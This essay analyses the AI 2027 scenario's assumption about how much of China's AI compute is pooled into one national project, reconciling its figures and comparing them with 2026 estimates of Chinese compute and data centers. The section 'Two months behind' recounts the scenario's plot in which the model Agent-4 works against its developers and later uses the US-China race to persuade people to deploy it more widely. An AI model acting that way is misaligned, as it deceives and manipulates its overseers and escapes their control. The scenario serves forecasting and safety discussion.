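# How much of China's AI compute would be pooled in one national project: the assumption in AI 2027

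## What share did AI 2027 assume, and how does it grow?

*AI 2027* is a scenario of AI progress published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It starts in mid-2025, runs past the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) and follows two fictional rivals: OpenBrain, the leading US AI company, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese one. In the chapter for mid-2026, the Chinese leadership nationalizes the country's AI research, gathers the best researchers around DeepCent and sends most new AI chips to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a data center complex with guarded offices and housing at the Tianwan nuclear power plant (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The figures for how much of China's computing power goes to this project are spread across the story, its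 footnotes and a separate compute forecast.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written by Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five authors, estimates from public information how many AI chips the world will make through December 2027, who will own them and who will use them. It describes its sections on production and distribution as relatively informed and independent of the story, and most of the later material as far more conditional on it. The web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the scenario one of many possible futures. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work), with medians somewhat later. The authors also consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than their account of 2027. This matters for the Chinese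 project because only the first step of its growth falls in 2026.

### The unit and the shares

Dean counts only what the forecast calls AI-relevant compute. A chip qualifies if its Total Processing Performance, a measure of raw calculating speed, is at least 4,000 and that speed divided by the chip's area is at least 4. Nvidia's A100, the top chip of 2021, is just above the threshold. Nvidia's H100, the standard advanced chip of 2024, scores about 15,800 and 19.4 on these measures, so as a rule of thumb, a chip counts if it is at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

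Dean then adds up different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's processing performance by that of an H100. In a footnote on China's purchases, Kokotajlo and colleagues have China acquire about 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s (450,000 H100e), 2 million Huawei 910Cs (800,000 H100e) and roughly a million weaker chips that it imports legally (250,000 H100e) between mid-2025 and mid-2026. One smuggled GB300 thus counts as much as nearly 19 of the Huawei chips. Together, these purchases double China's total from 1.5 million to 3 million H100e in a year. The unit is most accurate for training. For running finished models, Dean treats it as a strong proxy but uses memory bandwidth where precision matters.

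Four shares are easy to confuse. The national share is China's fraction of the world's AI-relevant compute. The pooled share is the fraction of China's compute that works for the one national project, wherever the chips are, and the site share is the fraction physically located in the CDZ. If a chip in an Alibaba data center runs DeepCent's experiments, it counts toward the pooled share but not the site share. Multiplying the national share by the pooled share gives the project's world share, which is the fraction of the world's compute that the Chinese project controls and the number to compare with OpenBrain's. AI 2027 does not use these names and often switches between the quantities, which explains some of the disagreements between its figures.

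### The path from mid-2026 to December 2027

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026. The DeepCent-led collective uses almost half of it. Over 80% of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), rising above 90% by the end of the year. The site is still mostly empty. It has enough power capacity for the largest centralized cluster in the world, but is at least a year away from having the chips to fill that capacity.

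In AI 2027, the CDZ has 40% of China's compute by February 2027 and 60% by August. A footnote for August, in the copy of the scenario that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds another 15% that DeepCent uses outside the CDZ for lower-stakes work. For December 2027, Dean has China devoting 90% of its compute to AGI development, and a chart in the AI Futures Project's web edition ends with 70% of the country's compute in the CDZ. In the table, "implied" marks totals that follow from the sources' numbers but are not stated in the sources.

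| Date | National share | China's compute | Pooled share | Site share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 12% | 3M H100e | almost 50% | near zero, with over 80% of new chips on the way | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| February 2027 | not given | about 5M H100e (implied) | not given | 40% (2M H100e, 2 GW) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| August 2027 | 10% | about 8.3M H100e (implied) | 75% (60% on site, 15% elsewhere) | 60% (5M H100e, 4 GW) | Manuel |
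| December 2027 | 13% | about 13M H100e (implied) | 90%, if all AGI development is one project | 70% | Dean; AI Futures Project |

The totals fit Dean's forecast well. Dean puts the world's stock at 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. China's 12% share of that is 4.8 million, close to the 5 million that February's figures imply. For the months just before December 2027, Dean uses a world stock of 80 million, and China's 10% share is 8 million. AI 2027 is therefore consistent about how many chips China has, but less careful about the shares.

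The companies in the collective combine their computing work gradually during 2026. At first they share only ideas, while each finishes the jobs it already has running. By the end of the year they share model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) and split tasks between their data centers. One campus might run the first and largest phase of training, another might generate artificial data for that training, and another might run research experiments. The "almost 50%" of mid-2026 therefore seems to count the compute of all the firms that have joined, even though most of them still use it for their own work. The figure doesn't describe compute that one project can direct until close to December.

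AI 2027 gives no pooled share for February 2027, but we can calculate one. It puts OpenBrain's compute at double DeepCent's, and Dean puts the leading US company's average use in that quarter at 7 million H100e. DeepCent would then have about 3.5 million, or 70% of China's 5 million.

On that estimate, the state pools existing chips once, in 2026, and the project then grows almost entirely through the new site. In mid-2026 the collective has roughly 1.5 million H100e, nearly all of it in the member companies' own data centers. By the following February it has 3.5 million, of which 2 million are in the CDZ and about 1.5 million are outside. In August, 15% of its 8.3 million, or about 1.25 million, is outside. Over the same fourteen months, compute outside the collective in China grows from about 1.5 million H100e to 2.1 million, while the country's total nearly triples.

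### How the site share grows

The CDZ can go from nothing to 60% of China's compute without anyone moving an old chip, because the stock grows so fast that recent chips soon outweigh all earlier ones. The arithmetic is short. Let s be the site share at the start, let the country's compute grow by a factor g, and let a fraction f of the new chips go to the site. For every unit of old compute there are now g units, of which g − 1 are new. The site has s + f(g − 1) of them. Dividing by g gives the new site share:

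s/g + f(1 − 1/g)

If the site starts with no compute and receives 80% of new compute (f = 0.8), it holds 40% of the total after the total doubles once. Each further doubling halves the site's existing share and adds 40 percentage points, so the share rises to 60% after the second doubling and 70% after the third. It approaches 80% but never exceeds it, because the site's share of total compute cannot grow larger than its share of new compute.

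These are exactly AI 2027's figures for February, August and December 2027, but the dates do not fit. Two doublings from the 3 million H100e of mid-2026 would give 12 million, which China reaches only around December 2027 in the forecast. Three would give 24 million, nearly twice what Dean's numbers allow.

The February figure has the clearest problem. In their footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that China has sent 80% of its new chips to the CDZ since mid-2026 and that its compute has doubled since early 2026, so the CDZ has 40% of the country's compute. But the doubling starts several months before the diversion does. From mid-2026, compute grows from 3 million to 5 million H100e, so sending 80% of the new chips to the CDZ gives it 32% of the total, and sending 90% gives it 36%. To reach 40%, the state would have to send all 2 million new H100e to the CDZ, or move about 400,000 H100e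 of older hardware there in addition to the 80%.

Most of the error is gone by August. In its footnote for that month, AI 2027 assumes that close to 100% of new compute has gone to the CDZ over the past several months. Starting from 32% in February and adding all of the next 3.3 million H100e gives a share of 59%, which is practically the same as AI 2027's 60%. If 90% of new compute went there after February, the share would be 55%. The August figure therefore holds up if nearly all new compute goes to the CDZ for half a year.

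The CDZ's share also depends on how fast China's compute stock grows, so it doesn't measure political will alone. If the stock had grown by only half between mid-2026 and August 2027, sending every new chip to the CDZ would have given the site one third of the total.

The formula also works for the pooled share if the project gains chips only from new supply, but the last two rows of the table are then hard to reconcile. If 75% of 8.3 million H100e is pooled in August and every new chip joins the project until the total reaches 13 million, the pooled share in December is 84%. Reaching 90% would mean taking roughly 800,000 H100e from companies that were using them for something else.

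### Where the authors' figures disagree

The national share has at least four values: 12% in the story for mid-2026, 10% in the story for August 2027, 13% in the forecast for the end of 2027, and 15% in *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project. *Why America Wins* predicts that China's 2024 share will stay about the same through 2027. The values differ partly because the sources count compute differently. The story's 3 million H100e are chips in China, while Dean's distribution section separates owners from users and includes compute that China uses abroad in China's total.

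For late 2024, Dean gives China's four big technology companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) 9% of the world's compute, and owners outside the United States other than these four another 9%. Dean counts about half of that second group's compute as used by China, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese firms probably use it or smuggle it home. That gives China 13.5%, which Dean rounds to 14%. The same calculation with the 2027 ownership shares, 8% and 5%, gives 10.5%, but the forecast has 13%. Perhaps Dean meant to include more of the chips smuggled to smaller Chinese firms, which Dean mentions but gives no line in the list of owners. Up to a third of the compute behind the 2024 figure may be outside China. DeepCent could use those chips remotely, and they would then count toward the pooled share, but they cannot be in Tianwan.

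"Almost all" also varies in meaning. In the August 2027 chapter, almost all of China's compute works for DeepCent, and the footnote to that passage puts the share at 75%. In the follow-up post, the AI Futures Project has China pool 10 of its 15 percentage points of world compute, or two thirds. A few lines later, the post lists as a conservative assumption (meaning generous to China) that the country centralizes almost all of its compute. The national project's share of world compute is therefore 7.5% using the August figures, 10% in the post and about 12% in the forecast. In the August story itself, DeepCent has 10%, which is all of China's compute. The evidence is too weak to call this a guess, but the AI Futures Project seems to have had in mind a national project with about a tenth of the world's compute, and not to have worried much about which factors produced that figure.

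Two other passages are harder to reconcile with the rest. On a summary page, the AI Futures Project writes that all new chips go to the CDZ in 2026 and that the CDZ itself has 10% of the world's AI-relevant compute. Using Dean's world total for the end of that year, 10% would be 4 million H100e, which is twice what the CDZ has in the story in February 2027 and about four fifths of all the compute China owns. The 10% is probably the share of the whole project or the country rather than of the site. In the slowdown ending, one of the scenario's two, DeepCent works entirely out of the CDZ by December 2027, and OpenBrain has half of the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent. DeepCent's share is therefore 10% again. But if the project uses only the site, and the site has 70% of China's compute, the pooled share is 70%, not 90%.

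The share from which China rises to 90% is also unclear. In one passage, Dean assumes that China put 20% of its compute into AGI development in late 2024. With China holding 14% of the world's compute, that is about 3% of the world total. The passage on 2027 instead gives the earlier share as 40%, or 2% of world compute. But 40% of 13% is about 5%, which matches neither the 2% nor the 3%, so the 40% looks like a slip. The difference matters because, without any new chips, a rise from 20% to 90% multiplies China's compute for AGI work by 4.5, while a rise from 40% multiplies it by a little over 2.

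The 90% figure does not by itself show that China pools its compute, because Dean puts all AGI development in China on one line, while listing OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AGI efforts of Google and Meta separately. The figure would be the same if Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek each put 90% of their chips into AGI work and worked separately. Dean has Google reaching 90% by the end of 2027 without any government merger. The single project appears in the caption of a chart near the top of the forecast, where Dean expects China to unify its compute "towards a single national AI effort". Dean gives the 90% in one sentence, without a derivation, in the part of the forecast that is supposed to be independent of the story. Anyone who cites it as independent support for the scenario's pooling is probably counting the same guess twice.

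## Why did the authors assume pooling, and what depends on it?

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, gives most of the reasons for assuming pooling. It argues that China cannot close the gap in chips by 2027 and that AI progress depends on how much compute a single project has. If both claims are right, pooling compute is the only large gain the Chinese state can achieve by its own decision.

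### Why the argument starts with chips

The group estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, five times China's 15%, and expects little change through 2027. It cites public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as US companies. It also estimates that export controls make compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If US companies don't pay this premium, they add about 6.4 times as much compute a year as Chinese companies, so the gap would widen slightly.

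The group doesn't think domestic production will change this in time. Huawei's chips come close to the H100, but Huawei has relied on wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that the US barred in 2022 from selling advanced chips to China. SMIC, the main Chinese alternative, has lower yields and lacks the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The group expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if the US keeps enforcing its controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

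China's advantage in electricity matters little in this argument, because a country needs power for AI only once it has the chips. The argument that talent also matters little is weaker. The AI Futures Project models a research workforce that is 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, and finds that progress becomes only 25 times faster because compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. The group concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make very little difference. But if speed grows as a constant power of the workforce, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, and two to four times the talent would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times faster. The true effect is probably smaller, since the modeled workforce is more skilled as well as larger, but it isn't negligible. This objection is weaker in the 2027 of the story, when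 AIs do most of the research and need chips to run.

The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute (not all of it for AI), OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek "barely" 1%. China as a whole had 15%, so its best-known AI lab could use only about a fifteenth of the country's compute. The government could change this distribution by ordering companies to share data centers, whereas it can't simply order SMIC to improve its chip yields. In its August 2027 chapter, AI 2027 calls centralization China's "only advantage".

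### The political trigger and the limits

In the story, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party has long preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the party convince him that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalize AI research.

The authors offer very little evidence for this change of mind. A footnote in Manuel's copy contrasts the leader's suspicion of software with the party's serious efforts to speed up the semiconductor industry. Those efforts give reason to expect the state to fund chips, but they don't show that it would merge rival AI companies. Dean gives the share of compute going to AGI development without discussing Chinese politics. The AI Futures Project says that about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed the scenario as a whole, but its introduction doesn't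 report how often the players acting for China chose to pool compute. The trigger seems to be the authors' judgment about what a worried leadership would do.

They treat the same step in the United States with more caution. When officials there bring up nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, the President's advisers warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he holds off. In a footnote on taking other companies' data centers, the authors warn about a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resist. There is no comparable scene for Chinese companies, whose reluctance appears only as a reason why the first shares are below 100%.

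AI 2027 gives the collective only about half of China's compute in mid-2026 because companies need the rest for services throughout the economy, especially the recommendation algorithms of internet platforms and social networks, and much of it sits in small clusters scattered around the country. The CDZ gets only 80% of new chips because companies have already secured many large orders for other uses and don't want to give all their compute to the national effort. Those orders run out over time, which is presumably why the share passes 90% by the end of the year. By August 2027, sites without hardened security stay outside the centralized effort because the leadership fears US cyberattacks.

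Pooling 50% of China's AI compute need not leave Chinese internet users with less than they had before. By Dean's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100e in late 2024, of which 80%, or 950,000, did something other than AGI development. If the state pooled half of the 3 million H100e in mid-2026, 1.5 million would remain for other uses, over 50% more than they had eighteen months earlier. The assumption mainly requires competing companies to work together in 2026, and the authors give less support for this than for any other part.

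### What pooling is worth

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project gives the pooled Chinese project 10% of world compute and the leading US project 15–20%. US compute stays scattered, but the group expects companies to concentrate it somewhat on their own. The table compares several versions of the assumption with OpenBrain's 20% in the story. The two cases without pooling use the essay's figure for DeepSeek and the average share of China's four big technology companies in Dean's forecast, which has them owning a combined 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2027.

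| Case | National share | Pooled share | Project's world share | Compared with OpenBrain's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's 90%, with the story's mid-2026 national share | 12% | 90% | 10.8% | 54% |
| Story, August 2027 | 10% | 75% | 7.5% | 38% |
| *Why America Wins* | 15% | two thirds | 10% | 50% |
| Complete pooling | 12% | 100% | 12% | 60% |
| No pooling, average big technology company | 12% | 17% | 2% | 10% |
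| No pooling, DeepSeek | 15% | 7% | 1% | 5% |

Whether China pools its AI compute matters far more than how much of it is pooled. If China has 12% of the world's AI compute, pooling two thirds of that gives the national project 8% of the world total, compared with 2% for a single large company. Raising the pooled share to 90% adds less than 3 points. The differences among the authors' figures for the pooled share therefore matter little to the race. With pooling, the leading Chinese project has about half of OpenBrain's compute, and without it, about a tenth.

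Pooling cannot produce parity at these national shares. With 12% of the world's compute, China would have only 60% as much as OpenBrain even if it pooled every chip in the country. To match OpenBrain while pooling 90%, it would need a national share of about 22%. The only combination within the authors' ranges that gives parity is a national share of 15%, complete pooling and a US leader at the bottom of its range. To take the lead, China would need more chips. In a scenario for 2028, Anthropic, the US AI company, describes China catching up with or even overtaking America by using American compute.

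The multiplication also makes the Chinese project look stronger than it is, because it treats every H100e as equally useful. According to a footnote in Manuel's copy, DeepCent has to combine more chips, of lower average quality and different makes, which strains the connections between them. Much of the hardware also lacks CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so DeepCent's training code is slower and fails more often. In the story, the newly stolen Agent-2, OpenBrain's research model, rewrites the software and removes most of this handicap in about a month. Without that help, a pooled share of 75% would be less useful than the table suggests.

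The AI Futures Project lists three assumptions in its essay as conservative:

- The US continues to enforce chip sanctions poorly.
- China centralizes almost all of its compute while the US barely centralizes.
- China does this quickly, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027.

Relaxing any of these assumptions widens the US lead, so they are "conservative" for an essay that argues the US will stay ahead. But *AI 2027* also warns that a close race will push the US to take risks with dangerous AI. Assuming fast and nearly complete pooling makes the race closer, so for that warning it is the opposite of conservative.

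### Two months behind

By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing at half its pace, mainly because it has less compute. Its AIs speed up algorithmic research 10 times, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain's. Chinese leaders don't think pooling is enough. Some want to try again to steal model weights, others want to act against Taiwan, and the government also seeks an arms control treaty.

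The small gap matters most in the United States. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs in September that Agent-4, the company's newest model, is working against its developers, and asks to take it out of use. The evidence is circumstantial, and company leaders weigh it against the risk that a pause would give China the lead, since "DeepCent is just two months behind". In October, a joint committee of company and government representatives considers the same argument. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, and the AI later uses the race with China to persuade people to deploy it ever more widely. The AI Futures Project lists among its takeaways that an international race toward superintelligence leads to cutting corners on safety.

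In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which could speed up research 70 times, with a more transparent model that speeds it up 20 times. By December, the US and China have AIs of similar capability, as feared.

The US saves its position by pooling compute as China did. By August the White House has drawn up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry, to give other companies' data centers to OpenBrain. In November the President carries out a version of this plan. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

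In August, US companies together have 70% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 50%, so about 71% of US compute is pooled in OpenBrain. That's close to the 75% of China's compute pooled in DeepCent. When both countries pool to about the same degree, the ratio between the two projects' compute is roughly the ratio between the two countries', so China no longer has an advantage from pooling.

### Would the race be close without pooling?

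Besides pooling, China keeps up in the story through theft and leaks. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, summarized the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In his sentence on the race, he wrote that China steals the weights of the leading American AI and maintains near-parity, but he did not mention pooling. The theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 removes most of OpenBrain's lead, but it does little for how fast DeepCent works afterwards.

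A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the theft puts both projects level in February, and a project with a fraction p of OpenBrain's compute then takes 1/p times as long to make the same progress. After T months, it has reached the point where OpenBrain was after pT months, so its lag in months is

(1 − p) × T

With half of OpenBrain's compute, DeepCent is three months behind in August and four in October. AI 2027 puts the lag at two months on both dates. The last Chinese spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, which could explain part of the difference. With a tenth of OpenBrain's compute, as an average large Chinese company would have, the lag is 5.4 months in August and 7.2 in October. That is close to DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026, before the collective began sharing its computing work. On these assumptions, the theft closes the gap once,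 and pooling makes it reopen more slowly.

The formula probably exaggerates how much staying separate slows labs down. DeepSeek had between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's compute, so by the formula it should have fallen about ten months further behind every year. Instead it released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, although the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, thinks the true gap was wider. The project attributes such results largely to leaks. It says rivals learn a lot by talking to a model, reading the papers about it and hiring its developers, and that this has kept all the big companies in both countries within about a year of each other. Chinese labs have also gained ground without merging. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best US and Chinese models has narrowed from an estimated 12–14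 months to two or three.

So a close race in 2026 doesn't need pooling. Late 2027 in the story is harder to judge. By then both governments have tightened security and the US has caught the last spy, so DeepCent must train its own models, and compute matters more because there is less to copy. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect leaks to stop entirely by then, which would keep an unpooled DeepCent closer than the formula implies, perhaps four to six months behind in October, though that is a guess. A lag of that size would change the decision about Agent-4, because the committee could stop for a few months to investigate and probably still be ahead.

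It would also put DeepCent in the same range as OpenBrain's American competitors, which the authors imagine as 3–9 months behind. Those companies can create pressure to race by themselves. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two US rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month going into 2027. But the authors still treat China as the obstacle to the US slowing down alone, because Washington has legal means to stop an American company and none to stop DeepCent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the group's next scenario, in which analysts again insist that China will carry on if the US slows down by itself. The solution in that scenario is for the US and China to regulate AI jointly.

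## How do the assumed figures compare with China's compute in 2026?

In late 2026, China has about as much AI compute as AI 2027 assumed, though its share of the world total is probably smaller than assumed. The scenario is least accurate about how concentrated that compute is. The best-measured of China's largest data centers has about 4% of the compute that AI 2027 gives the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) for February 2027, and the largest Chinese technology company seems to have about a fifth of the country's AI compute.

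### China's total

No public register lists China's AI chips, so researchers estimate the total by adding up the chips the country gets from each source. The most detailed estimate, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in spring 2026, is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
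| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Company filings make the legal imports fairly easy to count. For compute rented abroad, ChinaTalk simulated a total from known clusters, such as the one ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for clusters nobody has found. In a companion article, ChinaTalk started from the computing needed to train and run China's models and also reached about 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork, so their agreement only modestly supports the estimate.

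AI 2027's figure for mid-2026 is 3 million H100e, excluding rented compute. ChinaTalk's figure is 1.8 million without rented compute, but it mostly covers chips bought by the end of 2025. China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). That is about 2.2 million H100e if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, or about 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit ones.

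The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a higher estimate of China's access in October, 4.6 million H100e including 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That leaves 3.6 million in China. The scenario's 3 million was therefore probably a little high for mid-2026, but well within the uncertainty. For the end of the year, Dean's forecast implies 4.8 million including compute used abroad, very close to the institute's 4.6 million. The two diverge more in 2027, when the institute expects 8.8 million and AI 2027 implies about 13 million by December.

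### Did the forecast neglect Chinese chips?

In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a paper about Huawei's system for linking 384 of its chips, a critic objects that Dean's section on chip production "basically completely ignores China". Someone from the forecast's side replies that the forecast did estimate China's compute, counting domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases. They say CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as the hardware US companies can buy, and that those companies invest four to five times as much. They also think China has a serious chance of overtaking the US in compute after 2030.

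The critic's point about the production section is fair, but the story's total already includes 2 million Huawei 910Cs bought in the year to mid-2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips of all types in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which suggests about 1.15 million over those twelve months. AI 2027 also underestimated each chip's performance, rating a 910C at 0.4 H100e, while Epoch AI later estimated about 0.76. The two errors nearly cancel, since on Epoch AI's figures Huawei made at most about 750,000 H100e in that year, compared with the story's 800,000.

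Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use slower memory, so they suit only part of the work of running models. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

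Other estimates are lower still. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress range for Huawei's 2026 output that works out at 155,000–400,000 H100e. But domestic chips have become more important in China. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

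US export policy could change China's total faster than Huawei can. If the US exported 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those exports would roughly double the H100e in the country.

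### Why estimates of the national share differ

Estimates published in 2026 put China's share of global AI compute at between 5% and 14%, compared with 12% in the scenario. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different chips as China's.

Smuggling accounts for part of the spread. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates. One is based on indictments and press reports of diverted chips, scaled up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The other is based on the number of gray-market sellers in China and the volumes they handle. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100e. Epoch AI also puts publicly alleged smuggling, almost 300,000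 H100e, at a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those two sources.

Adding ChinaTalk's estimate for rented compute gives three possible values for China's share of world compute at the end of 2025. The last two columns show the project's share if the state pooled 50% or 90% of the compute in that row.

| What counts as China's | H100e | National share | Project's world share at 50% | At 90% |
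|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2M | 5.5% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.9M | 8.5% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Also compute rented abroad | 2.9M | 13% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| AI 2027, mid-2026 | 3M | 12% | 6% | 10.8% |

Most published shares fall within this range. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI that builds on Dean's work, puts China at about 5%, so it probably leaves out most smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, which includes rented compute, is 14% of the 20 million it uses as a world total. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates in its *Geopolitics of AI* overview that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

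China's share also depends on the unit. The *Europe 2031* forecast puts it at 5% in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. By those figures, one H100e in China draws more than twice as much power as the world average. Measuring in gigawatts therefore makes China's share look too large in a comparison of AI projects.

China's share of the world's AI compute has probably fallen during 2026. If Nvidia alone adds 23 million H100e this year, the world's stock will pass Dean's figure of 40 million by December, and the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimates for China will be less than 11% of it. Without the compute it rents, China would have about 8%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at nine to one, which also gives China about 8% if the US has 72% of the world's compute.

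The best estimate for chips in China itself seems to be 8–9% of the world's compute. Pooling 90% of that would give the project less than 8% of the world's compute, or about two fifths of OpenBrain's 20%. Using this estimate instead of the assumed national share lowers the project's share by about 3 points, more than the difference between pooling 75% and 90%. Rented compute could make up the loss, but only if US rules and foreign data center owners allowed the project to use it.

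### The largest site

The best-studied large AI data center in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its compute for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings have enough cooling for AI, and three were running by August 2026. The researchers used Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to judge which chips were installed.

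Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. These buildings use about 170 MW. The paper projects 104,000 H100 equivalents once the fourth building opens, probably in December, and 141,000 in early 2028.

The CDZ's 2 million H100e would be about 25 times what Horinger has now. The CDZ would also have nearly twice the compute of today's biggest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times as much as Horinger. Horinger has 2–4% of the compute in China, whereas AI 2027 assumed the CDZ would have 40%.

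The power figures don't match either. At Horinger's efficiency, the CDZ would need 4.2 GW rather than the scenario's 2 GW.

Some Chinese sites may be larger than Horinger, but probably not by enough to affect this comparison. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's in Wuhu.

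The strongest candidate for a much larger site belongs to Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had finished a 1 GW site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. The report relies on one unnamed source and gives no location. At Horinger's efficiency, 1 GW would power about 480,000 H100e, over half of Huawei's output for the year, so the site is unlikely to reach capacity soon. Even at capacity, it would have a quarter of the compute assumed for the CDZ.

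Other large projects are still mostly plans. DeepSeek reportedly intends to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). A 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, so the site would have 80,000 H100e, about the same as Horinger. Envision, a Chinese green technology company, opened a campus in Ulanqab in August that is designed to grow beyond 2 GW (Envision, 2026). The campus resembles the CDZ of mid-2026, which had plenty of power and few chips, but building a campus is easier than filling it with chips.

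A secret site could escape the satellite searches, but it would still need chips. Two million H100e would be more than half of all the AI compute in China, even on the Institute for Progress's high estimate.

### Who has the compute?

The best public breakdown by company covers all data center capacity, including ordinary web servers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of this capacity and rents nearly all of what it occupies. State-owned telecom carriers own about a third. These shares overlap, since a carrier can own the building where a technology company runs its chips.

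Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, but this doesn't show how many AI chips each has. Huawei both makes and owns the chips at Horinger. Smaller developers have much less compute. Z.ai reportedly runs several clusters of over 10,000 chips each, and Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscribers in July to save compute for existing ones.

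Local governments spread capacity out further by competing for investment. In *Backlash vs boom*, Chen (2026) describes a nationwide competition in which towns and counties attract new data centers away from some major cities, amid worries about overbuilding.

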